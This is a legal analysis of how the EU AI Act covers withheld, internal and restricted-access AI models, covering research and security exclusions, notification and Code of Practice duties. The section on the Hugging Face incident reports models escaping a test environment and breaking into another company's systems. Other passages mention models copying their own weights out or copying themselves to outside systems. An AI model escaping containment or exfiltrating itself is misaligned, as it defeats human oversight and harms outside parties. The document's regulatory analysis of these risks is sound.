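The next sentence of Recital 97 may make these distinctions irrelevant for most withheld models. It provides that systemic-risk models should always be subject to the relevant duties because they could cause serious harm. Since this sentence directly follows the exemption for internal processes, the natural reading is that providers of systemic-risk models cannot use that exemption. A developer's most capable internal model will usually be above the training threshold for this class.

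A developer could reply that the word "relevant" keeps the Act's other conditions in place. The duties for models would then become relevant only once a model is placed on the market, so "always" would have no effect on a model that never is. The sentence might mean only that providers of systemic-risk models cannot rely on exemptions such as the one for open-source models. But Article 53(2) already expressly denies them that exemption, so this reading would leave the sentence with little to add, especially since it comes straight after the rule on internal use.

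Paragraphs 53 to 59 of the European Commission's Guidelines, which explain market placement, do not mention the sentence. Their example of essential internal processes applies to general-purpose models as a whole. One could infer that the Commission thinks a systemic-risk model can also benefit from the exemption, but silence in a non-binding document is a risky basis for that conclusion. The recital is the better guide to what the legislators meant.

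Pistillo builds his argument on integration and quotes the exemption only in a footnote. The exemption is a serious problem for him if it covers ordinary research and coding, because those are the most common reasons to build an internal system. The sentence on systemic-risk models removes much of that problem but also narrows his argument, since the case for covering internal use of a less capable model is weaker.

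### The case against coverage

The wording of the articles is the main obstacle to coverage. Article 2(1)(a) mentions putting into service only for systems, not for models. The definitions of a provider, in Article 3(3), and of putting into service draw the same distinction. Because three provisions match, the omission looks deliberate rather than a drafting mistake. Pistillo raises the possibility that the legislators saw no need to mention models because integration into a system already covered them. That would be a strange way to draft, since it would leave an important part of the Act's scope to a recital.

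California's SB 53 explicitly requires large developers to assess and manage catastrophic risks from the internal use of their models. The AI Act has no comparable article, and Pistillo acknowledges that it does not clearly include internal models. The Code of Practice mentions using models to develop other models, and lists the ability to automate AI research as a source of systemic risk. However, these passages set out what a provider should assess for a model the Act already covers, and cannot extend the Act to a model it does not otherwise cover.

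Recitals help courts interpret a regulation's articles, but they cannot override them. Pistillo relies on a 1989 judgment of the Court of Justice, *Casa Fleischhandels*, for the use of recitals in interpretation. He cites a series of other judgments for those limits when he rejects a reading of Recital 109 that would widen the Act's exemption for scientific research. A developer could use these other judgments against his reading of Recital 97.

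The outcome depends on whether Recital 97 explains the term "placing on the market" or extends its meaning. The recital works as an explanation when a developer sells a chatbot, because customers receive the model's abilities through it, but when only the developer's staff use the system, nobody outside the company receives anything. Article 3(10) refers to supply, which normally involves someone else. The legislators added the words "for own use" to the definition of "putting into service" when they wanted to include self-supply.

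The articles do not clearly exclude internal use, so this argument is not decisive. They leave "supply" undefined, refer to "use" without specifying the users and include supply free of charge. A court could therefore rely on Recital 97 to resolve the ambiguity. A developer that asks the court to disregard the recital also takes a risk, because the exemption for purely internal processes appears only there. If the court then adopted the broad reading of market placement, the developer could not rely on that exemption.

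Another objection is that the Act defines "placing on the market" and "putting into service" separately. If any internal use in a business counted as placing on the market, that term would include almost everything that counts as putting into service for own use. Pistillo concedes that the only remaining difference would be uses outside a business. He also notes that one definition refers to use "on the Union market" and the other to use "in the Union". Internal use by a developer's engineers in Dublin would not obviously be use on the Union market, even though it takes place in the Union.

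The objection is strong against the broad reading of market placement, and therefore against the Commission's example of essential internal processes, but it is weaker against the integration rule. That rule keeps the two terms separate and gives one event the legal effect of the other when a model is inside the provider's own system. The legislators stated this effect explicitly, so it doesn't result from stretching a definition.

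The Act also makes more sense without covering internal models than Pistillo suggests. He cites Patrick Van Eecke and Bartholomäus Regenhardt, who describe the duties for general-purpose models as a "light" version of those for systems. If the legislators meant to regulate models more lightly, they may also have meant to regulate them only after release. This explanation works for ordinary models but is less convincing for systemic-risk models, because the legislators wrote that those should always be subject to the relevant duties.

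On balance, the integration rule gives the Commission a credible basis for treating an internal model with systemic risk as covered when the developer's staff in the EU use it. The argument is weaker for other general-purpose models, and weaker still where no AI system is involved.

### Use only in the United States

Even a court that accepted the integration rule would need to find a link with the EU, because putting into service and placing on the market each count only if they happen there. The word "always" in Recital 97 does not remove this requirement. If only engineers in San Francisco use an internal model, their employer has not put a system into service in the EU.

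It is not always obvious where a system is used, and Pistillo notes that the meaning of "in the Union" remains unclear. An engineer in Dublin who logs in to a server in Oregon probably uses the system in the EU, because she gives it instructions and receives its answers there. The answer is less clear if the model runs in a European data centre and every user is in California. The Act refers to use rather than storage or computation, which suggests that the data centre's location alone would not count as use in the EU.

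A developer could therefore take an internal model outside the Act by denying its European staff access. That would cause little disruption if most of its researchers work in the United States, and it would do nothing to make the model safer, because someone who stole the model could still use it against a European hospital.

The Commission's example of essential internal processes might also link an internal model to the EU market. Suppose engineers in California use an unreleased model to maintain a chatbot that Europeans use. The Commission refers to people "in the Union" when it discusses rights, but its example does not specify where the internal process or the customers must be. A literal reader could conclude that the model is on the EU market because the chatbot depends on it, but the definition in Article 3(9) requires someone to make the model itself available there, and non-binding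 guidelines cannot remove that condition. The Commission would need a closer connection, such as the paid search of European customers' code.

A better argument for coverage is that the European Commission treats everything a provider develops from one pre-training run as the same model. If OpenAI trains a public model further and keeps the result for its own researchers, the internal version is part of a model that is already on the EU market. OpenAI's duties then continue for that version, even if nobody in Europe uses it. This argument does not apply to an internal model from a new pre-training run, and if that model is used only in the United States, the case against coverage is much stronger.

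### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from their test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. OpenAI later reported that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role. The incident made it much harder to assume that an unreleased model is harmless to outsiders.

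In the Lawfare article *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Eliška Andrš (2026) uses the incident to argue that the Act may cover models that their developers never release, so companies cannot assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the law. She considers the question especially important for recursive self-improvement, since the AI systems that build new AI systems would often be internal. Andrš cites the consolidated text of 27 July 2026, so she regards the question as still open after the Omnibus amendments.

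Zhang Ying reaches a more sceptical conclusion in Huxiu's *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026), an article on unreleased models and the law. Zhang describes the model as an internal research model that OpenAI never intended to release. Zhang argues that the Act's definitions of a general-purpose model, a provider and placing on the market, read together, would leave it outside the Act, but allows that there is real room for interpretation over how far a provider's duties apply to tests before a model is placed on the market. Zhang attributes the gap to legislators who pictured a model as a finished product with a release date.

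Whether the Act covers the model depends on how OpenAI used it. If staff in the EU worked with the model through an internal research tool, OpenAI had put a system into service there, and the integration rule would treat the model as placed on the market. OpenAI would then have had to assess the model's systemic risks and report any serious incident. If OpenAI only tested the model, it could argue that it had not put the model into service for any purpose, and it could also rely on the Act's exclusions for research and testing.

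If the model was not in the systemic-risk class, the exemption for purely internal processes would also matter. An evaluation may not be essential for providing a product, but a break-in at another company can affect the rights of people whose data that company holds. Hugging Face has users and staff in Europe, so some of those people could well be in the EU. It would be awkward, though, if the model fell under the Act only because it had broken into a company, since the duty to assess its risks would then begin after the harm. The condition about people's rights makes more sense if it also covers uses that are likely to affect those rights, and a test of hacking ability could meet that standard before any harm occurs.

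On the opposite reading, the break-in doesn't bring the model under the Act, because OpenAI never supplied the model to anyone in the EU and an attack is not a form of supply. Article 2(1)(c) doesn't apply either. An agent's commands might count as output, but it would be odd to say that the victim of an attack uses them, and the provision covers systems rather than models. OpenAI might still be liable under other laws, such as those on computer crime, but it would have no duties under the AI Act for this model.

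OpenAI could have had duties under the Act however the dispute over internal use is resolved, for two reasons. First, the research model may have shared a pre-training run with a model that OpenAI already sold in Europe. Huxiu points out that developers usually build their most advanced models by further training existing ones rather than starting from scratch. Zhang treats this practice as a weakness in the Act, but under paragraph 23 of the Guidelines it would bring many internal versions within the Act's scope. Second, OpenAI's phrase "broadest confirmed role" implies that other models took part. If one of those was on the EU market, OpenAI had duties for that model whatever the status of the research model.

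*The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Hannes Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) concludes that OpenAI's incident was reportable under the Act but that future incidents may not be. It also notes that OpenAI disclosed the events to the AI Office. The disclosure doesn't show that OpenAI regarded the research model as covered, since a company may inform a regulator as a precaution or because of another model. A regulator that has to rely on companies disclosing for such reasons could miss an incident in which every model involved is new, internal and used only in the United States.

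The Commission may yet take a clearer position. Huxiu cites a report by Euractiv, an EU policy news outlet, that internal models may soon come under the EU's safety rules. That could mean a new reading of the existing text or a change to it. The difference matters for US-only models, because the Commission can use guidelines to clarify what counts as internal use in the EU, but it would need legislation to remove the requirement for a link to the EU.

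## The exclusions for research, development and national security

The AI Act excludes some research and some military and national security uses. A developer that is still training and testing a withheld model can rely on the research exclusions. Those exclusions probably no longer apply once staff in the EU use the model to build products or partners there use it on their own software. The national security exclusion depends on what a system is used for, so a developer does not qualify merely by withholding a model as too dangerous to release.

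### The three research provisions

Article 2(6) excludes an AI system or model, along with its output, if scientific research and development is the "sole purpose" for which its developer "specifically developed" it and put it into service, according to the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Subject matter, scope, definitions, AI literacy*. Because the exclusion depends on the model's purpose, it can last for the model's whole life.

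Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development work on a model or system until the developer places it on the market or puts it into service. Pistillo points out that the exclusion covers work on the model, not research that people do with it. An engineer who checks whether a new model writes secure code is testing the model, but a colleague who uses it to write the company's software is not. Other EU laws still apply to the excluded work.

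The definition of a general-purpose AI model in Article 3(63) excludes models "used for research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". A model outside the definition cannot be a systemic-risk model, so its developer has none of the duties for general-purpose AI models. The phrase "used for research" is broader than the wording of Article 2(8), since it could describe a model that researchers use to build other models. Recital 97 narrows it to models used solely for research, development and prototyping, so a model that also ranks the developer's job applicants would not be excluded.

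The better reading is that the research exclusion ends when a provider puts a system containing the model into service. Under the integration rule, the model then counts as placed on the market. A developer could object that this rule applies to general-purpose models and that, under the definition above, a research model is not yet one. But every new model is a research model until its release, so on that argument the rule would not cover a new model launched inside a public chatbot, which it was plainly meant to cover.

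### Scientific and product-oriented research

The Act does not define scientific research or product-oriented research, but Recital 25 treats them differently. Product-oriented research is outside the Act only until the resulting model or system reaches the market or enters service, while a system built and used only for scientific research stays outside even after that. Recital 25, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, adds that any other AI system used for research remains subject to the Act. An ordinary commercial chatbot therefore remains subject to the Act when a laboratory uses it to analyse data.

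To find the boundary, Pistillo uses REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which also treats the two kinds of research differently. REACH defines scientific research and development as experimentation, analysis or research under controlled conditions, using less than one tonne of a substance a year. The European Chemicals Agency considers conditions controlled if measures are in place to limit the exposure of people and the environment, for instance by allowing only qualified staff to handle the substance. Product and process orientated research is scientific development related to a product or to the further development of a substance. The agency gives the example of scaling up a production process in a pilot plant or in full production.

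Based on these definitions, Pistillo suggests that AI research is scientific if it takes place at laboratory scale under controlled conditions and does not aim to improve the developer's models, products or training methods.

Some interpretability research, which tries to work out how a model produces its answers, fits both criteria. In one of Pistillo's examples, OpenAI trained models with a design similar to GPT-2, a language model from 2019, and forced most of their weights to zero so that researchers could follow the computations more easily. Nobody would buy such a model. Pistillo also mentions "model organisms", models that researchers train to have a fault, such as a hidden objective, so they can study it.

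Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on Google's Gemini models, is close to the opposite case. The company says AlphaEvolve has made data centres, chip design and AI training more efficient, including the training of the models it runs on. Pistillo lists better use of graphics processors as an example of product-oriented research, and much of AlphaEvolve's work is of that kind.

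A frontier model that helps to build its successor would not qualify for the exclusion in Article 2(6). Its developer trained it for a wide range of tasks, so it was not "specifically developed" for science. Staff are likely to use it for other work too, such as maintaining existing products. Most importantly, the successor is usually a commercial product, so helping to build it is not purely scientific research. The developer might instead build a research agent around the model and claim the exclusion for the agent alone. Pistillo leaves open whether Article 2(6) can cover a purpose-built system that contains a general-purpose model. Even if it can, the agent would not qualify if it were used to improve the company's next commercial model.

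### Objections to the comparison with REACH

Scale is a poor guide to whether research is scientific. Pistillo himself mentions the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. The paper announcing its discovery of the Higgs boson had about 3,000 authors. A very large AI model built only to answer physics questions could be just as scientific.

The one-tonne limit also has no good equivalent for AI. The weight of a chemical roughly indicates how much of it could reach people, but the computing power used to train a model is a less reliable indicator of exposure. A huge model in a sealed test environment may affect nobody outside, while a much smaller one with internet access might break into a company's servers. The controlled-conditions requirement therefore carries over to AI better than the quantity limit does.

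Purpose is a more useful criterion, though one project can have several purposes. A new training method may begin as basic research and end up in the developer's next model. Interpretability research can help a company find faults in a model it wants to sell. If any later commercial benefit made research product-oriented, almost nothing a commercial developer did would count as scientific. A court could avoid this result by looking at why the developer built and used the model at the time, but most of the evidence would be in the developer's own files.

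Recital 159 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) supports a broader interpretation of scientific research, including technological development, applied research and privately funded research. Under that interpretation, much of the work at Anthropic or OpenAI could be scientific. However, the GDPR relaxes only certain rules for researchers, whereas none of the AI Act applies to what Article 2(6) excludes. The AI Act also deals separately with product-oriented research, which would be largely unnecessary if the scientific exclusion already covered such research.

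*In Search of the Lost Research Exemption* (2025), an article by law professor Michèle Finck in GRUR International, finds the research exclusions ambiguous and difficult to apply, according to a summary by the University of Tübingen, where she works. Researchers cannot be sure when their work falls under the Act, so the exclusions may not protect them as legislators intended. Finck asks for clearer guidance on how to interpret the exclusions. The European Commission has heard similar requests from others, according to Interoperable Europe's *Guidelines implementing AI Act*.

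Finck is mainly concerned about researchers who may have to comply without knowing it. Kostov (2026) likewise suggests that the "sole purpose" condition may protect scientific freedom too little. *Beware! The AI Act Can Also Apply to Your AI Research Practices* (2025) argues that the legislators did not take into account the common practice of publishing models alongside scientific papers. A university that posts a small model online may be placing it on the market, and so may come under the Act sooner than a company that withholds a far more powerful one.

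That outcome is hard to defend on safety grounds, but widening Article 2(6) to help universities could also exempt the most capable internal models from the Act. The purpose criterion separates university research from those models better than scale does, and large scientific projects could still qualify for the exclusion. Under that criterion, the exclusion would cover an interpretability experiment with no planned product, but not a model that writes code for its commercial successor.

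### How long "before" can last

Articles 2(8) and 3(63) apply before a model reaches the market, and neither sets a time limit, so a model that its developer only trains and tests can stay outside the Act for years. The unreleased Anthropic model from 2022 that METR learned of could still be outside the Act if the company has never used it for anything else. By contrast, the Act limits real-world tests of high-risk AI systems to six months, with a possible six-month extension, according to the European Commission's question-and-answer page on the Act.

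The word "before" could be read to assume a later release, so that the exclusions would not cover a model its developer never intends to sell. This reading would make little difference in practice, because the duties for models would still depend on market placement. It would also make a model's legal status depend on plans that can change at any time. OpenAI's reported decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, for example, would by itself have brought the model within the definition of a general-purpose AI model, which would be a strange result.

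A better test is how the developer uses the model. If the integration rule applies to internal systems, the period "before" market placement ends when staff in the EU start doing their ordinary work with a system that contains the model. If only staff in the United States use it, the period may never end.

Article 2(8) excludes staff's research on a new, unreleased model, even when they use an older model to build it. A developer could argue that the exclusion also covers the older model, but excluding work on the new model does not mean that the tool used to build it is excluded too. If it were, a developer could keep its best internal model outside the Act indefinitely by always having another one in training.

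The change from testing to use can be gradual. Pistillo quotes Anthropic's account of an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6. The company made several versions available internally while late-stage training continued, and a growing number of staff used them for both evaluation and provisional work. Ordinary use can therefore begin before training ends, so an unfinished model is not necessarily one that its developer is only testing.

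Pistillo also finds it unclear which stages of development Article 2(8) covers. It could cover planning, the main training run and later training to improve the model, or only some of these. The question matters more for a model that its developer later sells than for one that never leaves the laboratory, because some duties for a marketed model concern work done before its release.

### Partner previews and tests that escape

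A developer might describe early access for selected partners as testing. Anthropic called its model Mythos Preview, but the name has no legal effect. The legal treatment depends on whether the partners were helping to test the model or using it for their own purposes.

Anthropic supplied Mythos to the Glasswing partners as a working tool for their own business. What the partners learned may also have helped Anthropic improve the model, but this is still supply, even if they reported the model's mistakes, because Article 3(10) does not require use to be the only purpose.

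If Anthropic gives an outside company access to an unreleased model only to test it for weaknesses, the company is contributing to the model's development and gains no tool for its own work. That access fits Article 2(8) much better, provided the testing takes place in a controlled environment.

The last condition matters because Article 2(8) does not exclude testing in real-world conditions. *EU AI Act Research Exemptions Under Scrutiny*, an article on healthcare, draws a similar distinction for hospitals: technical checks unrelated to a system's clinical purpose may still be development, but testing that goes further can fall within the Act. By analogy, running Mythos on dummy code is closer to a laboratory test than running it on a bank's payment system.

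Under Article 3(57), some real-world testing does not count as placing a system on the market or putting it into service. The developer must meet the conditions of Article 57, which covers testing schemes supervised by regulators, or Article 60, which covers tests of high-risk systems. These rules apply to systems, not models, and a tool that searches code for flaws would not normally be high-risk. A partner preview that a developer arranges on its own would therefore not qualify for this exception.

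The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Article 2(8) would normally exclude an internal evaluation like OpenAI's if the models were unreleased and not yet in service. The exclusion does not cover real-world testing, which Article 3(57) defines as testing a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment, in order to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act. OpenAI had not set out to do that, so the incident does not easily fit the definition, although one could argue that the evaluation became a real-world test once the models attacked another company's live infrastructure. The exclusion may therefore have covered the research model despite the damage. It would not have covered any model already on the EU market, since Article 2(8) applies only to work done before that point.

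### Military and national security purposes

Article 2(3) preserves the member states' powers over national security, whatever type of body a state entrusts with the work. It also excludes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as they are placed on the market, put into service or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A related rule excludes systems that are not on the market or in service in the EU if their output is used there exclusively for such purposes.

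These exclusions mention AI systems but not models. Articles 2(6) and 2(8) refer to both, so the omission looks deliberate. If a developer sells a general-purpose model only to a European intelligence agency, the system the agency builds with it is outside the Act, but no exclusion expressly covers the model.

On a literal reading, the AI Office could demand documents about a model whose only use is secret, even though the Act does not apply to the system containing it. A member state could object that such a demand interferes with its powers over national security, which the Act "shall not, in any event, affect". This argument is stronger than claiming that the word "systems" includes models, particularly if the state commissioned the model for its own agency, though it is weaker if the agency bought a commercial model.

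The word "exclusively" rules out mixed purposes. A ministry that uses a system only to plan military operations can rely on the exclusion. If it also uses the system to process benefit claims, the exclusion does not cover that civilian work, but the words "in so far" keep the military work outside the Act. The European Commission's question-and-answer page describes the exclusion as covering systems "exclusively designed" for these purposes. But the Act refers to how a system is supplied or used, "with or without modification", so an ordinary commercial system can qualify when an army uses it only for defence.

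A private company can also qualify, such as a defence contractor that runs a system solely for an army, because the exclusion applies regardless of the type of entity. But the exclusion depends on the purpose of the activity for which someone supplies or uses the system. Anthropic's reason for withholding Mythos Preview is therefore not enough, because the relevant activity is what its partners did with the model. Their work may make a country safer, but a bank that checks its own code is mainly protecting its business.

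For the same reason, the US export controls that interrupted access to Mythos 5 did not make its use a national security purpose under the Act. A government can restrict a product for security reasons while companies keep using it for ordinary commercial work. If every dangerous model qualified, the exclusion would exempt many of the models that legislators wrote the systemic-risk duties for.

Suppose a developer supplies one model to a European intelligence agency and to several European banks. The sales to the banks place the model on the EU market, so the developer has the duties for general-purpose models. The agency's use of its own system for espionage remains outside the Act. Under Recital 24, a system supplied for both excluded and civilian purposes likewise falls within the Act, but the agency can still use it for national security.

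If the developer gives the agency a version with fewer safeguards, and that version comes from the same pre-training run as the banks' version, the two would count as one "model" under the Commission's broad meaning of the term. The developer could not then use Article 2(3) to exclude the agency's version from its duties, because the words "in so far" apply only to systems. The member state could still invoke its own powers if the AI Office asked how the agency used the model. The developer would have a stronger argument that a model falls outside the Act altogether if it came from a separate pre-training run and was supplied only to the agency.

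## What the Act requires of a covered model that few people can use

A developer has almost the same duties for a covered systemic-risk model whether ten organisations use it or ten million. The first duty is to notify the Commission, often before training ends. Restricting access can help reduce a model's systemic risks, but it does not remove the duties. A few of them fit a withheld model poorly, especially the duty to publish a summary of its training data. Most of the duties apply only if the model reaches the EU market.

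### Classification

A model can enter the systemic-risk class before it has any users if its training takes more than 10^25 operations or if the Commission designates it. Under Article 51, which Eduverse's *General-purpose AI models* reproduces, the Commission can do this on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

Designation could matter for a smaller model specialised in hacking. The European Commission says in its answers to common questions about the Act that a model's autonomy or use of tools can be decisive. The model would still have to be general-purpose, so one that could only find software flaws would not qualify.

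Developers often train models on synthetic data, which is generated by another AI model. The European Commission counts the computation used to generate this data toward the threshold, unless the data is publicly accessible. For example, if a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for training and another 2 × 10^24 to generate private data, the total is 1.1 × 10^25, which puts the model over the threshold. The developer does not have to count the computation used to train the model that generated the data, however large that model was.

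### Notice before training ends

The current text of the Act, on the European Commission's *Article 52* page, requires the provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". According to Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 112*, legislators let the period start before the model meets the threshold because developers plan training carefully and allocate computing resources in advance. The Commission therefore expects providers to estimate the total training compute before they start the large pre-training run (Guidelines, paragraph 31).

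Suppose a developer plans a 100-day training run of 2.3 × 10^25 operations and does not intend to release the model publicly. At a constant rate, the run would cross the threshold on day 44. The developer cannot wait until then to give notice, because it already knows from its plan that the run will cross the threshold. If it completes its compute estimate on 1 March, the notice is due by 15 March, even if training starts in April.

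The notice can be short. The European Commission asks for the estimate to two significant figures, here 2.3 × 10^25, and a description of how the developer reached it, including any approximations. The developer can base the estimate on the hardware it will use or on the model's architecture. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold does not have to notify the Commission, but it should keep monitoring the total, because later training may raise it above the threshold.

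Whether this developer must notify depends on what it plans to do instead of releasing the model publicly. If it will supply the model to vetted banks in the EU, it is preparing to place a systemic-risk model on the market and must notify. If only staff in California will use the model, the developer will probably not be a provider under the Act. If staff in Dublin will use it, the answer depends on the dispute over internal deployment. A cautious developer would notify in that case, since the notice takes little effort and does not commit it to a release.

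The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that providers must notify "when developing a model with systemic risk", which could include a model for purely internal use, but later refers to models "to be placed on the EU market". The narrower wording fits the Act better, because Article 52 applies to the "relevant provider" and a provider is someone who places a model on the market.

A developer might intend the model only for its Californian staff, then decide a year later to supply a bank in Frankfurt. The model passed the threshold long before, so the two weeks have no obvious starting point. The most sensible one is the date of the decision, because the developer first knew then that it would become the provider of a systemic-risk model.

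Article 52(6) requires the European Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while respecting trade secrets. A developer could object that listing an unannounced model would reveal a trade secret. That objection would be hard to sustain for a model like Mythos, which Anthropic has publicised widely.

### Whether restricted access removes the systemic risk

A provider can argue in its notice that a model above the threshold should not be classed as a systemic risk. Under Article 52(2), it must show that the model, "due to its specific characteristics", exceptionally presents no systemic risk. The usual way is to show, for example with actual or forecast test results, that the model is less capable than the most advanced ones. The European Commission places the burden of proof on the provider.

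The developer of a withheld model would struggle to make that argument. Anthropic could not easily tell the public that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release and then tell the Commission that it lagged behind other models. A developer could more naturally argue that the model cannot cause harm on a large scale because only a few trusted organisations can use it. The Act's definition of systemic risk offers some support for this, since it refers to an impact on the EU market due to a model's "reach".

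Under paragraph 40 of the Guidelines, the European Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for leaving the class, so the argument fails if restricted access is a safeguard. The paragraph does not mention restricted access, but the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) treats it as a safeguard, listing "limiting API access to vetted users" among its examples of safety mitigations.

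The Commission has good reasons for its position. Restricted access is the developer's decision rather than a property of the model, and the developer can reverse it at any time. It also would not bind a thief who copied the weights. A model can also meet the definition without wide reach, through foreseeable harm to public health, safety or security. A model with ten users could cause such harm if one of them misused it.

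The developer could reply that the Guidelines are not binding and that the test in Article 52(2) is whether the model presents systemic risks, not whether it would present them without safeguards. A court might find this persuasive for a model that a handful of researchers use on isolated computers, but it is much less persuasive for one that about 200 organisations use over the internet.

According to the European Commission, a provider that contests the classification must still meet the extra duties while the Commission considers its arguments. If the Commission rejects the arguments, the model is treated as having been in the class since it met the condition. If the Commission accepts them, the extra duties end only when it informs the provider.

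A withheld model may also leave the class eventually, because the European Commission treats high-impact capabilities as a standard that rises as the leading models improve. A developer that kept a model to a few partners for several years could argue that newer models had overtaken it. The Commission may consider information that arrives after the original notice. If the Commission designated the model under Article 52(4), the provider must wait six months before requesting a reassessment and must offer new reasons.

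### Documents, copyright and representation in the EU

Article 53 applies to all covered general-purpose models. The current text, on the European Commission's *Article 53* page, requires the provider to keep technical documentation about training, testing and evaluation, and to give it to the AI Office or national authorities on request. This requirement suits a withheld model well because the documents go only to officials, whom Article 78 binds to confidentiality, and their content does not depend on the number of customers.

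The provider must also give companies that intend to build the model into their own AI systems enough information to understand what it can and cannot do. According to the European Commission, this includes the model's intended tasks, acceptable uses, technical requirements and the origin of its training data. If Anthropic supplies Mythos to a German security firm that builds a code scanner with it, the duty applies as it would for any other model. If only Anthropic's own staff use a model, nobody outside the company needs this information.

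A company that Anthropic has refused to vet might still say that it "intends" to integrate Mythos and ask for the information. The Code's Transparency chapter (European Commission, 2025) uses the same verb for the companies entitled to documentation, so it does not settle whether such a company qualifies. But the duty exists to help companies use a model in their products, which a company without access cannot do. The better reading limits the duty to companies that have access or have been offered it.

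A full account of a model's hacking abilities would help an approved partner use the model safely, but would also help an attacker who obtained the document. European Commission guidance offers little help here, because Article 53 protects trade secrets and confidential business information without mentioning security. A developer could usually treat details of its safeguards as confidential business information, but it would still have to disclose enough for the partner to understand the model's limitations.

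The requirement to publish a summary of training data suits these models least. The provider must use the AI Office's template, and the Act makes no exception for models with few users. Publishing the summary would reveal the existence of a model that the developer had not announced. The requirement still has a purpose, because authors whose books were used in training have the same interest in knowing this however many people use the model.

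A developer that sells a safeguarded version has an easier task. If Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 are legally one model, one training-data summary can cover both. The two may differ in later training, so the summary would have to include any data that Anthropic used only for Mythos.

The requirement to have a copyright policy is easy to apply to a withheld model because it concerns how the provider collects and uses data. The provider must respect rights holders' decisions to opt their works out of text and data mining. The European Commission allows a company to write one policy for all its models, so a withheld model adds little work.

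Under Article 54, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative there before placing a model on the market. The representative gives the AI Office someone to contact, which is as useful for a restricted model as for a widely available one. A provider established in the EU, such as Anthropic's Irish subsidiary, does not need a representative. A US developer with no EU office would have to appoint one before supplying its first vetted customer in the EU.

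### Evaluation, security and incidents

Article 55 adds four duties for systemic-risk models, all of which suit restricted release. The provider must evaluate the model, including by attacking it as a hostile user would; assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level; report serious incidents; and protect the model and the equipment that runs it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Decoded* (2024), a law firm's summary, adds that the evaluation must happen before the model first reaches the market and that the developer may use its own testers or independent ones.

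Cybersecurity matters more for a withheld model than for most others, because theft would defeat the purpose of withholding it. The Code (Samwald et al.) requires a register of every device and location that holds the weights, strong encryption, background checks on staff with access, and a review of access rights at least every six months. It also counts AI models as possible insiders, so the developer must guard against a model copying its own weights out of the company.

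The Code is less exact about which thieves the developer must keep out. At a minimum, Samwald and colleagues require protection against non-state attackers roughly comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. The developer must also consider "other expected threat actors", given what its model can do. A foreign intelligence service is an obvious candidate to try to steal a leading hacking model, but the Code does not name states or set a standard for resisting them.

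A small customer base makes incidents easier to trace. The developer knows who its users are and can require them by contract to report problems. The Act says only that the provider must report "without undue delay". Samwald and colleagues turn this into deadlines for a first report, which run from the day the company learns that its model was involved:

| Event | First report due within |
|---|---|
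| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental-rights rules | 15 days |

A company must report an event if it reasonably suspects that the model caused it. It must update the report at least every four weeks until the case is resolved, and submit a final report within 60 days after that. The European Commission considers that the Act's own reporting duty also covers cyberattacks and models that copy themselves to outside systems. A company would therefore have to report a break-in like the one at Hugging Face within five days if it involved a covered model, even if no customer had ever used the model.

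### The Model Report

The Code turns the general duties in Article 55 into specific steps. Most of the relevant providers, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have signed it, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers*. Meta announced in July 2025 that it would not sign, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

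A signatory first writes a Framework, which describes how it assesses and manages systemic risks across its models. For each model it then writes a Safety and Security Model Report for the AI Office. Samwald and colleagues set this timetable:

| When | What the signatory does |
|---|---|
| Within four weeks of notifying the Commission, and at least two weeks before market placement | Approves its Framework |
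| Within five business days of that approval | Gives the AI Office the full Framework |
| Before market placement | Completes a full assessment of systemic risks |
| By market placement | Gives the AI Office the Model Report |
| At least every six months, for its most capable models on the market | Updates the Model Report, with some exceptions |

The signatory may deliver the Model Report up to 15 business days late if the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The signatory must then immediately supply an interim report that explains why the risks are acceptable and whether the model changes the wider risk landscape.

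These deadlines depend on the date of market placement. If Mythos Preview first reached the EU market through a partner, Anthropic's report was due by the day that partner received access. If staff in the EU used the model through an internal tool from 24 February 2026, and this counted as placement, the report was due by that date. Anthropic's 24-hour check before internal use would have been much shorter than a full assessment, since Samwald and colleagues consider at least 20 business days appropriate for evaluating most systemic risks.

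Under Measure 7.1 of the Code, the Model Report must describe the versions of a model that the developer supplies "and/or" uses, and explain how their safeguards and risks differ. Samwald and colleagues also define "model" to include advanced versions with few or no safeguards. A report on Fable 5.2 that left out Mythos 5.2, the other version that the developer sells, would therefore be incomplete. The report must also explain how the developer has used the model, including to develop or test other models, so the AI Office would learn about internal research with a model that is on the market.

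Under Measure 7.3, the developer reports its evaluation results and compares the risks with and without safeguards. It includes at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge the results for themselves. It also outlines how it plans to develop the model over the next six months and how more advanced models may differ. Samwald and colleagues ask only for a "high-level description" of these plans.

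### Vetted access as a safeguard

Measure 1.2 requires the developer to keep assessing a model throughout its life. Between full assessments, the developer runs lighter tests at points it chooses in advance. Samwald and colleagues give changes in user access as an example of such a point, so Anthropic's decision to invite about 150 more organisations to use Mythos could trigger new tests. If the expansion materially undermined the reasons for considering the risk acceptable, Anthropic would also have to update the Model Report.

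Measure 4.2 allows a signatory to continue developing, supplying or using a model only if it has found the systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise it must act first, and one option is to restrict supply, so a restricted release can be a way of complying with the Code. Samwald and colleagues define "use" to include the signatory's own use, so a developer that withholds a covered model from customers must still find the systemic risks from its own staff's use acceptable.

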